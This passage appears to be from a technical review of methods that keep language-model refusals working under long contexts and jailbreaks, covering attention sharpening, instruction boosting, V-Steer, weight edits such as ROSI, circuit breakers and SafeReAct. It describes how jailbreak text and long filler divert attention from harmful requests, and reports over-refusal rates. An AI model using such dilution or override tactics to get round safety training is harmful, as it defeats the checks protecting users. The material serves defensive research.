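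An incoherent answer counts as safe, so Ghosh and colleagues also had a reward model rate the answers' coherence and helpfulness from 0 to 4. With matched texts, coherence in Llama 3 8B dropped from 2.5–3.0 to 1.4–2.0, which suggests that some of its safe answers made little sense. With general instructions, coherence stayed between 2.5 and 3.5. Helpfulness was low throughout, at around 1.

SafeSteer also requires a request's category before it can choose a vector. The condition vectors in CAST could identify the category, since Lee and colleagues built them for categories such as hate speech and crime planning. An agent's tool calls would need a separate test.

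## Redirecting attention to the request and the safety rules

Another group of methods changes how much attention heads copy from the most important tokens, such as those in the request or in a safety rule in the system prompt, rather than shifting activations along a direction. This can restore information that load has kept from reaching the point where the model decides how to respond.

### How added text dilutes attention

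To set its weights, a head compares vectors. The current token provides a query *q*, and each earlier token *j* provides a key *k*ⱼ. The score of token *j* is the dot product of the two, divided by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each vector. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

*s*ⱼ = *q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …)

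Suppose a request has 20 tokens, each with a score of 2, in a prompt with 100 other tokens that each score 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(0) is 1, the request contributes 148 to a total of 248 and receives about 60 percent of the attention. If the other text grows to 10,000 tokens, the request still contributes 148, but the total rises to 10,148, so the request's share drops to about 1.5 percent.

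Two simple methods can raise the share again. A boost multiplies the contribution of chosen tokens before the softmax divides by the total. Lowering the softmax temperature *T* divides every score by a number below 1, which widens the differences between them. At half the usual temperature, the request's tokens score 4 instead of 2, and the others still score 0.

| Prompt | Request ÷ total | Share of attention |
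|---|---|---|
| 100 other tokens | 148 ÷ 248 | 60% |
| 10,000 other tokens | 148 ÷ 10,148 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 others, request boosted tenfold | 1,478 ÷ 11,478 | 13% |
| 10,000 others, temperature halved | 1,092 ÷ 11,092 | 10% |

Boosting attention to the request works only if someone marks which tokens belong to it. Lowering the attention temperature doesn't require this, because it favours whichever tokens already score highest, but those may be the wrong ones.

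Attention in real heads is sparser than in this example. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that in prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 percent of the attention. A head can do this by giving filler very low scores. If the 10,000 other tokens scored −5 instead of 0, together they would add only 67 to the softmax denominator, and the request would keep 69 percent of the attention.

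Some dilution still occurs in trained models. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured it in safety filters by hiding harmful texts among harmless Wikipedia passages. In six filters, the attention that the deciding token gave to the harmful text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew from about 250 words to 32,000. This loss is substantial, but small relative to the 128-fold growth in input. Across 15 filters, the share of harmful texts detected fell by about 50 percentage points on average. When copies of the harmful text replaced the Wikipedia passages, detection fell by only 18 points, so most of the loss came from the surrounding text rather than from length.

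These filters had mostly learned from short texts, and tests by Fu and colleagues showed that general chat models cope better when the harmful request is explicit. But when the researchers split the harmful goal into fragments that the model had to piece together, the models handled an average of only 55 percent of requests safely without added context. That fell to 42 percent at 64,000 tokens, so most of the failures were not due to long context. Boosting attention to any one fragment would probably help little, since the harm appears only when the model combines them.

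### Attention Slipping and sharpening

The content of the surrounding text can also draw attention away from a request. In July 2025, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, described this in jailbreaks. They measured it with an attention rate, computed for each head at the last token of the prompt:

attention rate = (attention to the harmful request inside the jailbreak) / (attention to the same request alone)

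An attention rate of 1 means the jailbreak text has taken no attention from the request, and a rate of 0.5 means it has taken half. The researchers used 100 harmful requests and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In their first experiment, an automated attack repeatedly revised a block of text added to each request. In Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start to about 0.3 at the end. It also fell markedly in the other three models. The added text stayed the same length throughout, so its length could explain the initial 0.8 but not the drop to 0.3, which must have happened because the revisions changed the scores.

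Hu and colleagues then took finished jailbreaks of three kinds and replaced part of the added text with a meaningless placeholder. The more of the original text they left in place, the lower the attention rate and the more often the model complied. Two existing defences that alter words in the prompt also raised the attention rate as they became more effective. All of this evidence is correlational, since text that draws attention from the request might also weaken refusal in some other way.

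Their remedy, Attention Sharpening, lowers the temperature within the prompt:

weight′ᵢ = *A* · exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / (exp(*s*₁ / *T*) + exp(*s*₂ / *T*) + …), with *T* < 1

The scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on belong to the prompt's tokens. *A* is the total attention that the current token gives to the prompt, rather than to the answer written so far. Holding *A* constant means sharpening moves attention within the prompt without taking any from the answer.

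Hu and colleagues give two reasons why sharpening attention could help. If the harmful request already has the highest scores, sharpening concentrates attention on it and the model is more likely to refuse. If the jailbreak text has the highest scores, attention moves away from the request and toward that text, so the model may lose track of what the user wanted and write something that is harmless because it is off-topic.

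As an example of the second case, suppose a prompt contains only 20 request tokens that each score 2 and 20 jailbreak tokens that each score 3. The request receives 27 percent of the attention at the normal temperature but only 12 percent at half that temperature.

The researchers tested the method on jailbreaks that had succeeded against each undefended model, so the success rate without a defence was 100 percent. They also measured how much the method reduced answer quality on 805 ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval. The win rate is the share of these prompts on which GPT-4 judged the model's answer better than one from an older OpenAI model.

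| Model | Jailbreaks still successful | Win rate, unchanged | Win rate, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

On average, sharpening stopped about half of the jailbreaks and lowered the win rate by 2.4 points, with no extra computation. Lower temperatures stopped more jailbreaks but did more damage to ordinary answers. SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the prompt, stopped 71 percent of the jailbreaks, but its win rate was only 66 percent. Hu and colleagues' claim that sharpening significantly outperforms SmoothLLM is true of answer quality but not of the number of attacks stopped.

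The success rates do not show how often each of the two reasons applied. The distinction matters for an agent under ordinary load, because a model that loses track of a harmful request could lose track of a harmless one in the same way.

Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by sharpening only heads that already attend more to harmful text. For each head, they divided the average attention per harmful token by the average per filler token, then ranked the heads by how high this ratio stayed across input lengths. Sharpening the top 1 to 10 percent raised the six filters' average score on five sets of long inputs by 13 points. A much simpler method, splitting the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagging the whole input if the filter flagged any chunk, raised the average by 22 points but required more computation. Chunking would presumably miss a harmful goal split across chunks.

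Another of their experiments suggests that attention explains only part of the loss in detection. Deleting all the filler raised detection from 48 to 70 percent. Leaving the filler in place and multiplying the selected heads' attention to the harmful text by eight raised it by only 6 points. The same boost in randomly chosen heads did not help. The selected heads therefore contribute to detection, but strengthening them recovers less than a third of what removing the filler does.

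### Boosting marked text

A developer who knows which text matters can mark it instead of relying on the model's own scores to find it. PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost all increase attention to marked text, such as the rules in a system prompt. They differ in which attention heads they change and by how much.

PASTA, from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), changes only selected attention heads. To choose them, the researcher steers one head at a time on small sets of examples from several tasks, ranks the heads by the model's performance, and keeps those that rank highly on every task. This takes a thousand rounds of testing per task for a model with a thousand heads. PASTA then multiplies the selected heads' attention to all unmarked text by a small number, such as 0.01, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

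SpotLight avoids this selection. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, set a target share *ψ*\* for the marked text, usually 10 percent, and apply it to every head in every layer. If the current share *ψ* is below the target, SpotLight adds the same amount to the score of each marked token:

*s*ⱼ′ = *s*ⱼ + log(*ψ*\* / *ψ*)

If the marked tokens' share of attention is already at or above the target, SpotLight does nothing. Otherwise, it raises the share. The new share is slightly below the target because the attention weights must still sum to one after the marked tokens' weights increase.

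InstABoost, which Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, introduced, is simpler still. It adds a constant *B* to the score of every marked token in every head, whatever their current share:

*s*ⱼ′ = *s*ⱼ + *B*

This multiplies the marked tokens' contributions by exp(*B*), so a *B* of 2.3 gives the tenfold boost in the first example. The following calculation compares the three methods on heads that start with different shares on the marked text:

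| Share before | PASTA, if it selects the head | SpotLight, target 10% | InstABoost, tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 60% | 94% |
| 1.5% | 60% | 9% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 0.1% |

SpotLight does not change the first head's attention, while the other two methods reduce its attention to the rest of the prompt to almost nothing. In the last row, SpotLight raises attention to the rules to 9 percent in a head that normally gives them almost none. InstABoost barely changes that head, which may serve another function, such as tracking grammar or retrieving a name.

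The most direct evidence on refusal comes from SpotLight. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters a system prompt that listed harmful topics and told them to reply "I cannot answer" to requests about them. On WildJailbreak, using SpotLight to emphasise these instructions increased refusals of any kind by 6.2 percent on average, and refusals using the exact wording by 9.7 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B the increases were 9.4 and 28.3 percent, so much of the benefit was in following the required wording. The models also answered slightly more harmless requests on average, although two answered slightly fewer. Raising the target share of attention increased refusals further, but also made the models refuse many more harmless requests.

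PASTA did worse in the same test, making Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless request. The heads or the strength may have been poorly chosen, but the result shows that a fixed boost to a safety rule can draw too much attention away from the question.

Venkateswaran and Contractor also tested five-turn conversations in which the model had to keep following formatting rules. Over the conversation, accuracy dropped by an average of 18.2 percent without SpotLight and 9.3 percent with it. Repeating the rules at every turn reduced the unsteered model's drop from about 20 percent to about 5, though accuracy was still higher with SpotLight. These conversations were short compared with an agent's context, and the researchers leave very long contexts to future work.

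Guardieiro and colleagues support InstABoost with a simplified theory in which each layer applies if-then rules. Some rules come from the marked instruction and others from the rest of the prompt. If *m* instruction rules and *n* competing rules apply at once, then to override the instruction the competing rules must push harder by a factor of roughly

(*m* exp(*B*) + *n*) / (*m* + *n*)

With a tenfold boost and one rule on each side, the factor is 11/2, or 5.5. With one instruction rule and nine competing ones, it is 19/10, or 1.9. The protection therefore shrinks as the context contains more competing rules, which may happen under heavy load. The theory also predicts that a very large *B* will suppress context that the answer needs.

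They compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B. The tasks included expressing an emotion, adopting a persona, avoiding toxic text and answering factual questions. The table gives average success rates by type of task:

| Percent successful | Persona | Emotion | Toxicity | Questions | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 86.0 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| PASTA | 88.5 | 82.3 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 0.0 |
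| SpotLight | 79.0 | 92.7 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| InstABoost | 92.5 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 59.4 |

InstABoost was the most consistent method. It did better than the plain instruction on personas and emotions, and roughly as well on toxicity and factual questions. It also kept answers on topic. When asked to define art in a sad voice, the model wrote only about its own sadness with a strong SpotLight setting, but still discussed art with a strong InstABoost setting.

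Success in the jailbreak column appears to mean that the model answered a harmful request. The unmodified model scored 0.6 percent, which would be very strange for Llama 3 if the column counted refusals. If so, InstABoost often made an instruction override the model's safety training. InstABoost strengthens the effect of whatever text it is applied to, so developers should apply it only to text that users and web pages cannot alter. The 15 tasks do not test whether InstABoost can restore refusals under load.

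### Editing what the heads copy

Modern software computes attention quickly by never writing out the full table of weights, so a method that edits the weights can't use this shortcut. V-Steer, introduced in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, July 2026), avoids this problem by editing the values instead. A value is the vector that an attention head copies from a token after setting the token's weight. The model computes a value for each prompt token once and stores it for the rest of the answer.

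If *w*ⱼ is the weight of token *j* and *v*ⱼ is its value, the head's output is

*o* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Multiplying the value *v*ⱼ by 3.5 has the same effect on a head's weighted sum of values as multiplying the attention weight *w*ⱼ by 3.5, but leaves the other weights unchanged. Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to a system rule, 0.6 to a conflicting user instruction and 0.3 to everything else. By default, V-Steer multiplies the values of the favoured text by 3.5 and those of the conflicting text by 0.25, so the effective weights become 0.35, 0.15 and 0.3. Applying the same factors to the attention weights and rescaling would give 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, which also increases the influence of the remaining text.

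V-Steer uses a single pass over the prompt to choose which attention heads to edit. For each head, it calculates how much the system rule and the conflicting instruction each add to the score of the most likely first word of the answer. It edits only the heads where the conflicting instruction adds more than the system rule. In the tests, editing every head improved obedience slightly but raised the share of answers that broke down into repetition from 0.02 to 0.29 percent.

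Zeng and colleagues first tested simple conflicts, such as a system prompt that asks for English and a user who asks for French. Three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system prompt 4 to 18 percent of the time without V-Steer and 70 to 92 percent of the time with it. When a sentence was added to emphasise the system rule instead, they followed it at most 32 percent of the time. Editing attention weights instead of values got them to follow it 58 to 79 percent of the time, but made Llama 3.1 8B take 2.4 times as long per token, while V-Steer slowed it by about 1 percent.

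V-Steer's gains were smaller on the safety tasks in IHEval, a broader test of conflicts between instructions. These tasks check whether a model resists a user's attempts to take over its behaviour or extract protected text. V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 15 to 39 percent, and to 54 percent when the prompt also explained which instructions took priority. The best of the trained models in the comparison reached 86 percent. When the user's instructions agreed with the system prompt, V-Steer lowered Llama's scores on the two safety tasks by 8 to 9 points.

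Using V-Steer requires marking which text to strengthen and which to weaken. It is easy to mark the whole system prompt for strengthening and the whole user message for weakening, but at the default strength this lowered Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 66 to 58 percent, presumably because the user message contains the question. When the user message was weakened less, the MMLU score was 64 percent, and obedience to the system prompt still rose from 7 to 61 percent.

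The method seems best suited to instructions that an agent finds in a retrieved page or a tool output and should not obey. It is less suitable for the request to arrange a drug hand-off, where the user's own words contain the evidence of harm. Weakening those words could make the model less likely to obey the request, but also less likely to recognise that it is harmful.

### A safety rule that acts selectively

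Boosting a safety rule increases its influence on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In *The Safety Operator* (September 2026), Dherin, Munn and colleagues instead optimise the rule to affect harmful requests strongly and harmless ones as little as possible. They do this by measuring what the rule changes inside the model.

For a given request, let *a* be the vector that enters a feed-forward block at the last token when the prompt contains no safety rule, and let *b* be the same vector when the rule is present. The safety operator is a matrix that turns *a* into *b*:

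*S* = *I* + (*b* − *a*) *a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row. Multiplying *S* by *a* gives *a* + (*b* − *a*), which is *b*. The operator stretches space along only one direction, *b* − *a*, and the factor by which it stretches is

*λ* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*a*‖²

If *a* is (2, 1) and *b* is (3, 2), then *λ* is 8/5, or 1.6. If the rule changes nothing, *b* equals *a* and *λ* is 1. But *λ* can also be 1 when *b* differs from *a*, for example when *b* is (1, 3). Dherin and colleagues note that a *λ* near 1 shows a weak effect only if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and report that in practice they do.

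They then adjust the rule to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = average over harmful requests of (−*λ*²) + *ρ* · average over harmless requests of (1 − *λ*²)²

The first part rewards a large *λ* on harmful requests. The second penalises any departure of *λ* from 1 on harmless requests, with weight *ρ*. One version of the method adjusts the rule's token vectors directly, so the rule no longer corresponds to readable text. Other versions keep the original sentence and add either learned vectors or ordinary tokens after it.

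The main experiments used Gemma 3 1B, which is smaller than most models in this literature. Without a safety rule, it answered 26.5 percent of harmful test requests and refused 11.6 percent of harmless ones. A one-sentence rule cut harmful answers to 13.8 percent but raised over-refusal to 19.6 percent. The best optimised version of the whole rule lowered both figures by about 4 percentage points. A fairly readable addition lowered harmful answers by 3 points and left over-refusal about the same. With *ρ* at 5 or less, the model answered under 2 percent of harmful requests but refused more than half of the harmless ones.

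The improvements are modest, but they show that strengthening a safety rule need not increase over-refusal. Once the rule has been optimised, using it requires no change to the model at run time. Dherin and colleagues tested only two sizes of Gemma and no multi-turn conversations, and the benefits did not carry over reliably to other datasets. Since *λ* depends on the whole prompt, an engineer would have to optimise the rule with tool specifications and long documents in the prompt before relying on it in an agent.

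### What the task loses

Moving attention to a safety rule takes it away from other tokens. If those tokens contain the facts the model needs, the model may become safer but less able to do its job. The clearest evidence for this trade-off comes from query steering, which adds a vector to a head's queries to change which tokens the head attends to. Luo and colleagues analysed this effect in May 2026 and proposed a correction called Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP).

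Let *r* be the steering vector and *c* its strength. Replacing the query *q* with *q* + *c* *r* changes the score of token *j* to

*s*ⱼ′ = (*q* + *c* *r*) · *k*ⱼ / √*d* = *s*ⱼ + *c* (*r* · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

The last term is the only thing that steering adds. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to every score, so attention moves only if this term differs between tokens. For two tokens *i* and *j*, the difference is

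*c* *r* · (*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

If this is negative, attention moves from token *i* to token *j*. In a school mathematics problem, token *i* might be the price of a pizza and token *j* a comma. Luo and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which a model steered towards power-seeking replied that the price was missing, although it was in the prompt.

Query steering needs to move some attention to have any effect, so removing every part of *r* that changes the relative scores would also remove the effect. When an approximate version of this correction was tried, adapting the projection from AlphaSteer to keys, the steering largely stopped working.

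SKOP therefore prevents only the most harmful movement. For each head, it runs ordinary tasks and divides the tokens into a focus set, the smallest group that receives 80 percent of the attention, and a tail, which is everything else. It collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of tail tokens, and finds the few directions that account for 90 percent of their total squared size. If the columns of a matrix *U* are those directions, each of length one, the corrected steering vector is

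*r*′ = *r* − *U* *U*ᵀ *r*

For example, suppose a focus token has the key (3, 2), a tail token has the key (1, 2), and *r* is (−1, 2). The difference between the keys is (2, 0), and its dot product with *r* is −2, so steering would move attention from the focus token to the tail. The projection sets the first number in *r* to zero, which gives (0, 2), and the dot product with the difference becomes zero. Steering can still move attention between focus tokens whose keys differ in the second number, such as (3, 2) and (3, 5).

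SKOP steers every head but applies the projection only to the 20 percent in which the original vector would disturb focus tokens most. The results for Llama 3.1 8B include behaviours that the steering was meant to increase, scored from 1 to 4 by another model, and tests of ability:

| | Unsteered | Query steering | With SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
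| Truthfulness score | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| School mathematics, % correct | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Science questions, % correct | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |

Luo and colleagues report that SKOP made the loss of ability 5 to 7 times smaller while keeping over 95 percent of the steering effect. Results for Gemma 9B were similar. The advantage also held in longer contexts. In a 16,000-token context, unsteered Llama found a hidden fact 98 percent of the time. When the researchers steered it to put its answers in quotation marks, it found the fact 73 percent of the time with ordinary query steering and 88 percent with SKOP. It followed the formatting instruction 72 percent of the time with SKOP, compared with 36 percent with ordinary query steering.

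These tests covered truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and formatting, but not refusal of harmful requests. Some of these behaviours matter for safety, but the results do not show that SKOP would preserve refusals. A vector that makes heads attend to signs of harm might depend on the movement that SKOP removes.

SKOP thus partly answers the objection. An engineer cannot apply its projection directly to a boost such as InstABoost, which adds to the scores of marked tokens without changing the query, but can use its measurement to check how much attention the boost takes from each head's focus set on ordinary tasks. The engineer can then leave the boost off the heads that lose the most.

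### Attention or the residual stream

Steering the residual stream does not avoid this problem, because later layers compute their queries, keys and values from it. In the SKOP comparison, adding a fixed vector to the residual stream lowered Llama's mathematics score to 14 percent. The choice between the two approaches should therefore depend on where the safety signal fails.

Reweighting attention makes most sense when the engineer can mark the passage containing the harm or the safety rule, and the heads that normally attend to that passage give it less weight under load. Repeating the passage near the end of the prompt is worth trying first because it needs no access to the model's internals. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, repeating the original request and image reduced failures to refuse by 7.6 percent on average. If repetition helps but not enough, a reasonable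 next step is to boost attention to the passage in only the relevant heads.

Steering the residual stream is the better choice when information about the harm has already reached the last token before the answer but the model still does not refuse. This seems to be the more common problem with tools, because Rodríguez and colleagues could still read the harm at that token. More attention to the request would supply information that is already there, and it would not stop any heads that suppress refusal at the end of a chain of reasoning. Steering the residual stream also suits persona drift, which builds up over a conversation, so there may be no single passage to boost.

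These studies do not compare the two approaches on the same harmful requests under load, but an engineer can run a small test before choosing. The engineer boosts attention to the request, then measures the harmfulness reading and the refusal score at the last token. If both return to their levels in plain chat and the model refuses, reweighting is enough. If the harmfulness reading is high but the refusal score stays low, a gated push along the refusal direction is worth trying.

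## Training the signal to persist

Steering needs software that can intervene while the model runs, and a gate or probe adds a little computation to every request. Changing the weights avoids both problems. The engineer makes the change once and saves it in the ordinary model file, so anyone who runs the model gets the protection. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers cannot control how other people run them.

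Training a behaviour into the weights makes it less flexible than steering. An engineer can weaken steering for one user or turn it off for one request, but the same weights serve every request, and a different strength requires a different weights file. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares training, prompting and steering, and recommends changing weights when the new behaviour should be global and persistent, and steering when it should be conditional or temporary. By that rule, refusing to arrange drug hand-offs belongs in the weights, while a health assistant that refuses everything except health questions is a better case for steering. The paper's ratings, which it calls indicative, summarise other people's results.

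### Moving a steering vector into the weights

Some steering can move into the weights without any training. A linear layer multiplies its input *u* by a matrix *W* and adds a constant vector *b*. Adding a steering vector *v* to the result gives

*W**u* + *b* + *v* = *W**u* + (*b* + *v*)

so the engineer can store *b* + *v* in place of *b* and get the same activations with no extra step. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, extend this to pushes that vary with the activation, provided that the steered activation is a fixed matrix times the old one plus a constant. With a single number, for example, the rule *x*′ = 0.5*x* + 1.5 moves 1 up to 2, leaves 3 alone and moves 5 down to 4. Halving the layer's weights and constant, then adding 1.5, has exactly the same effect.

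Capping and gating do not fit this form because they act on only some activations, so an engineer who needs either must keep intervening at run time. The residual stream is also difficult to handle because the path that carries it from one layer to the next has no weights to edit. An engineer can still build a constant push into the previous layer's output, but generally not one that varies with the activation.

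On Llama 2 7B, three automated attacks succeeded 9, 4 and 1 percent of the time against Zhu and Khalili's version, compared with 10, 7.8 and 1 percent against ordinary difference-in-means steering. General knowledge scores were almost the same for both. The gain is small, and the comparison leaves out the unsteered model, so the version's main attraction is that it runs on standard software.

### Rank-One Safety Injection

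Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, edit the weights directly with a refusal direction. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), needs only 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. It finds the direction *r* by difference-in-means, scales it to length one, and changes every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

*W*′ = *W* + *α* *r* *m*ᵀ

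Here *m* is the average of the rows of *W*, *m*ᵀ is *m* written as a row, and *α* is the strength. The product *r* *m*ᵀ is a rank-one matrix, meaning that whatever its input, its output lies along the single direction *r*. For an input *u*, the edited matrix gives

*W*′*u* = *W**u* + *α* (*m* · *u*) *r*

Because *m* is an average of rows, *m* · *u* equals the average of the numbers in *W**u*. Suppose *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), so *m* is (2, 1). The input (1, 1) produces (3, 3), whose average is 3, and the edit adds 3*α* along the refusal direction. But the input (1, −3) produces (−5, 3), whose average is −1, and the edit subtracts *α* along that direction, pushing away from refusal. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee a push in the right direction on every input, and it needs to be tested on real prompts.

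In nine chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, it did. The researchers used 550 harmful instructions, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, and 512 harmless ones from Alpaca. The biggest gains came in models that had refused least:

| Model | Harmful refused, before → after | Harmless answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% |
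| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% |

On WildJailbreak, harmful responses fell from 91 to 37 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 15 to 2 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed by at most 0.6 points in any of the nine models. The largest loss on any ability test was 4.4 points, on yes-or-no reading questions in the smallest model.

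The edit does not test whether a request is harmful. Like a constant push, it relies on harmless requests being well short of the point at which the model refuses. Alpaca instructions are mostly innocuous in both wording and intent, so harmless requests with alarming words would be a harder test of over-refusal.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried ROSI on four Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them to ignore safety. These models refuse so rarely that comparing harmful and harmless prompts gives no clear refusal direction. The researchers therefore added a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, extracted the direction, edited the weights and removed the prompt. Safe responses to plain harmful requests rose from 66 to 100 percent in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and from 64 to 92 percent in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral version. Without the system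 prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe. Even with it, 82 percent of the jailbreaks in one test set still worked on the Llama version, down from 90 percent before the edit.

### Circuit breakers

An earlier method trains the model so that it can't continue once it starts to produce something harmful. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, record the activations of the original model on harmful text and penalise the trained model for resembling them:

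rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of the new and original activations)

The loss reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one. A second loss keeps activations on ordinary conversations close to their original values. The training uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small matrices to add to them.

Harmful responses, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, fell from 77 to 10 percent in Mistral 7B and from 38 to 4 percent in Llama 3 8B. Ability scores hardly changed, but refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent in Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent in Llama. The researchers also gave Llama 3 8B 100 harmful requests along with function definitions, a form of tool specification. Even when they forced the model to begin with a function call, harmful compliance was more than 80 percent lower than in the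 baselines.

Later work found weaknesses in circuit breakers. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke the protection completely with a stronger attack on the model's internal inputs, though the result may not carry over to ordinary text prompts. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, point out that circuit-broken models tend to produce gibberish where a user needs a clear refusal. The method also transferred poorly to reasoning models, so another group looked for a better training target.

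### SafeReAct

Training a model to reason often makes it less safe. The training might destroy whatever produced refusals, or it might leave that intact and strengthen something else. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. In a talk on the work, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang (2025) says that post-training masks safety rather than erasing it.

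The first evidence comes from prompts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to 45 and 33 percent of the requests in JailbreakBench. Three kinds of safety prompt lowered these rates to between 17 and 34 percent. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the best prompt cut the rate from 29 to 1 percent in both models. A prompt changes no weights, so some ability to refuse must have survived the training. But the prompts also lowered the models' scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, by 5 to 13 points, which suggested a trade-off between reasoning and refusal.

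To test this, the researchers removed weights that mattered for reasoning. They scored each weight *w* by

score = |*w*| × ‖*x*‖

where ‖*x*‖ measures how large the input to that weight is over a whole dataset. They listed the top 40 percent of weights on reasoning problems, struck off any that were also in the top 30 percent on safety data, and removed the rest. Harmful answers fell sharply in both models. Removing 20 percent of the weights at random made no difference.

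The random removal is a weak control because it did not spare the weights that mattered for safety. Li and colleagues also chose the two percentages partly by how safe the resulting model was on JailbreakBench, one of the tests in this experiment. A better control would remove the weights for some unrelated skill while sparing the same safety weights. It is also unclear what was masked, since Li and colleagues say that the R1-distilled models did not start from safety-trained ones. The evidence that these models can still refuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that reasoning stops them from refusing.

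The training method, SafeReAct, uses the pruned model as a target. The pruned model reads each harmful prompt with an added reminder not to generate harmful or misleading content, while the model in training reads the prompt alone. Training brings the second model's activations closer to the first's:

*L*(align) = sum over chosen layers of ‖*h*(harmful prompt) − *h*(pruned model, harmful prompt + reminder)‖

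*L*(retain) = sum over chosen layers of ‖*h*(reasoning example) − *h*(original model, same example)‖

total loss at step *t* = *α* (1 − *t*/2*T*) *L*(align) + *α* (*t*/2*T*) *L*(retain)

*T* is the total number of steps. With the default settings, *T* = 300 and *α* = 10, the weights on the two losses start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and finish at 5 each. The model learns the safer activations first and is then trained increasingly to keep its reasoning. The schedule comes from circuit breakers, but circuit breakers only push activations away from harmful ones, whereas SafeReAct moves them toward safer ones.

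The method needs harmful prompts but no written refusals. Li and colleagues took the prompts from HarmBench and used about 1,000 long reasoning examples for the second loss. They trained LoRA matrices on every fifth layer, using a single GPU. They compared the result with circuit breakers and with SafeChain, which trains on about 50,000 harmful prompts with carefully reasoned safe answers and costs over ten times as much. Each cell gives the harmful-response rate on JailbreakBench, then accuracy on GSM8K, in percent:

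| Model | Original | Circuit breakers | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33 / 88 | 2 / 85 | 27 / 63 | 0 / 87 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45 / 92 | 47 / 92 | 8 / 71 | 1 / 91 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43 / 93 | 41 / 85 | 9 / 79 | 0 / 91 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23 / 94 | 17 / 86 | 7 / 81 | 0 / 94 |

Accuracy on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, fell by only 1 or 2 points with SafeReAct. Circuit breakers worked well only on the Llama model. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the other models' output differs too much in style from the circuit-breaker training texts. They also trained circuit breakers on the layers they had chosen for SafeReAct, which may not have suited circuit breakers.

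SafeReAct also reduced harmful responses in two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, from 23 to 2 percent and from 27 to 3 percent. In a medical model, harmful responses fell from 66 to 6 percent, while accuracy on medical exam questions dropped from 77 to 74 percent. Refusals of the safe questions in XSTest barely changed across four models, going from 2–3 percent to 3–4 percent, though the researchers counted only answers with stock refusal phrases as refusals.

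These results are impressive for so little training, but the safety tests used plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, and Li and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation. AdvBench also supplied the safety data for the pruning step. Yin and colleagues also got good results on similar models by choosing training examples according to the size of the refusal cliff, so SafeReAct is not the only way to recover refusals in such models with little training.

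### Spreading refusal over more heads

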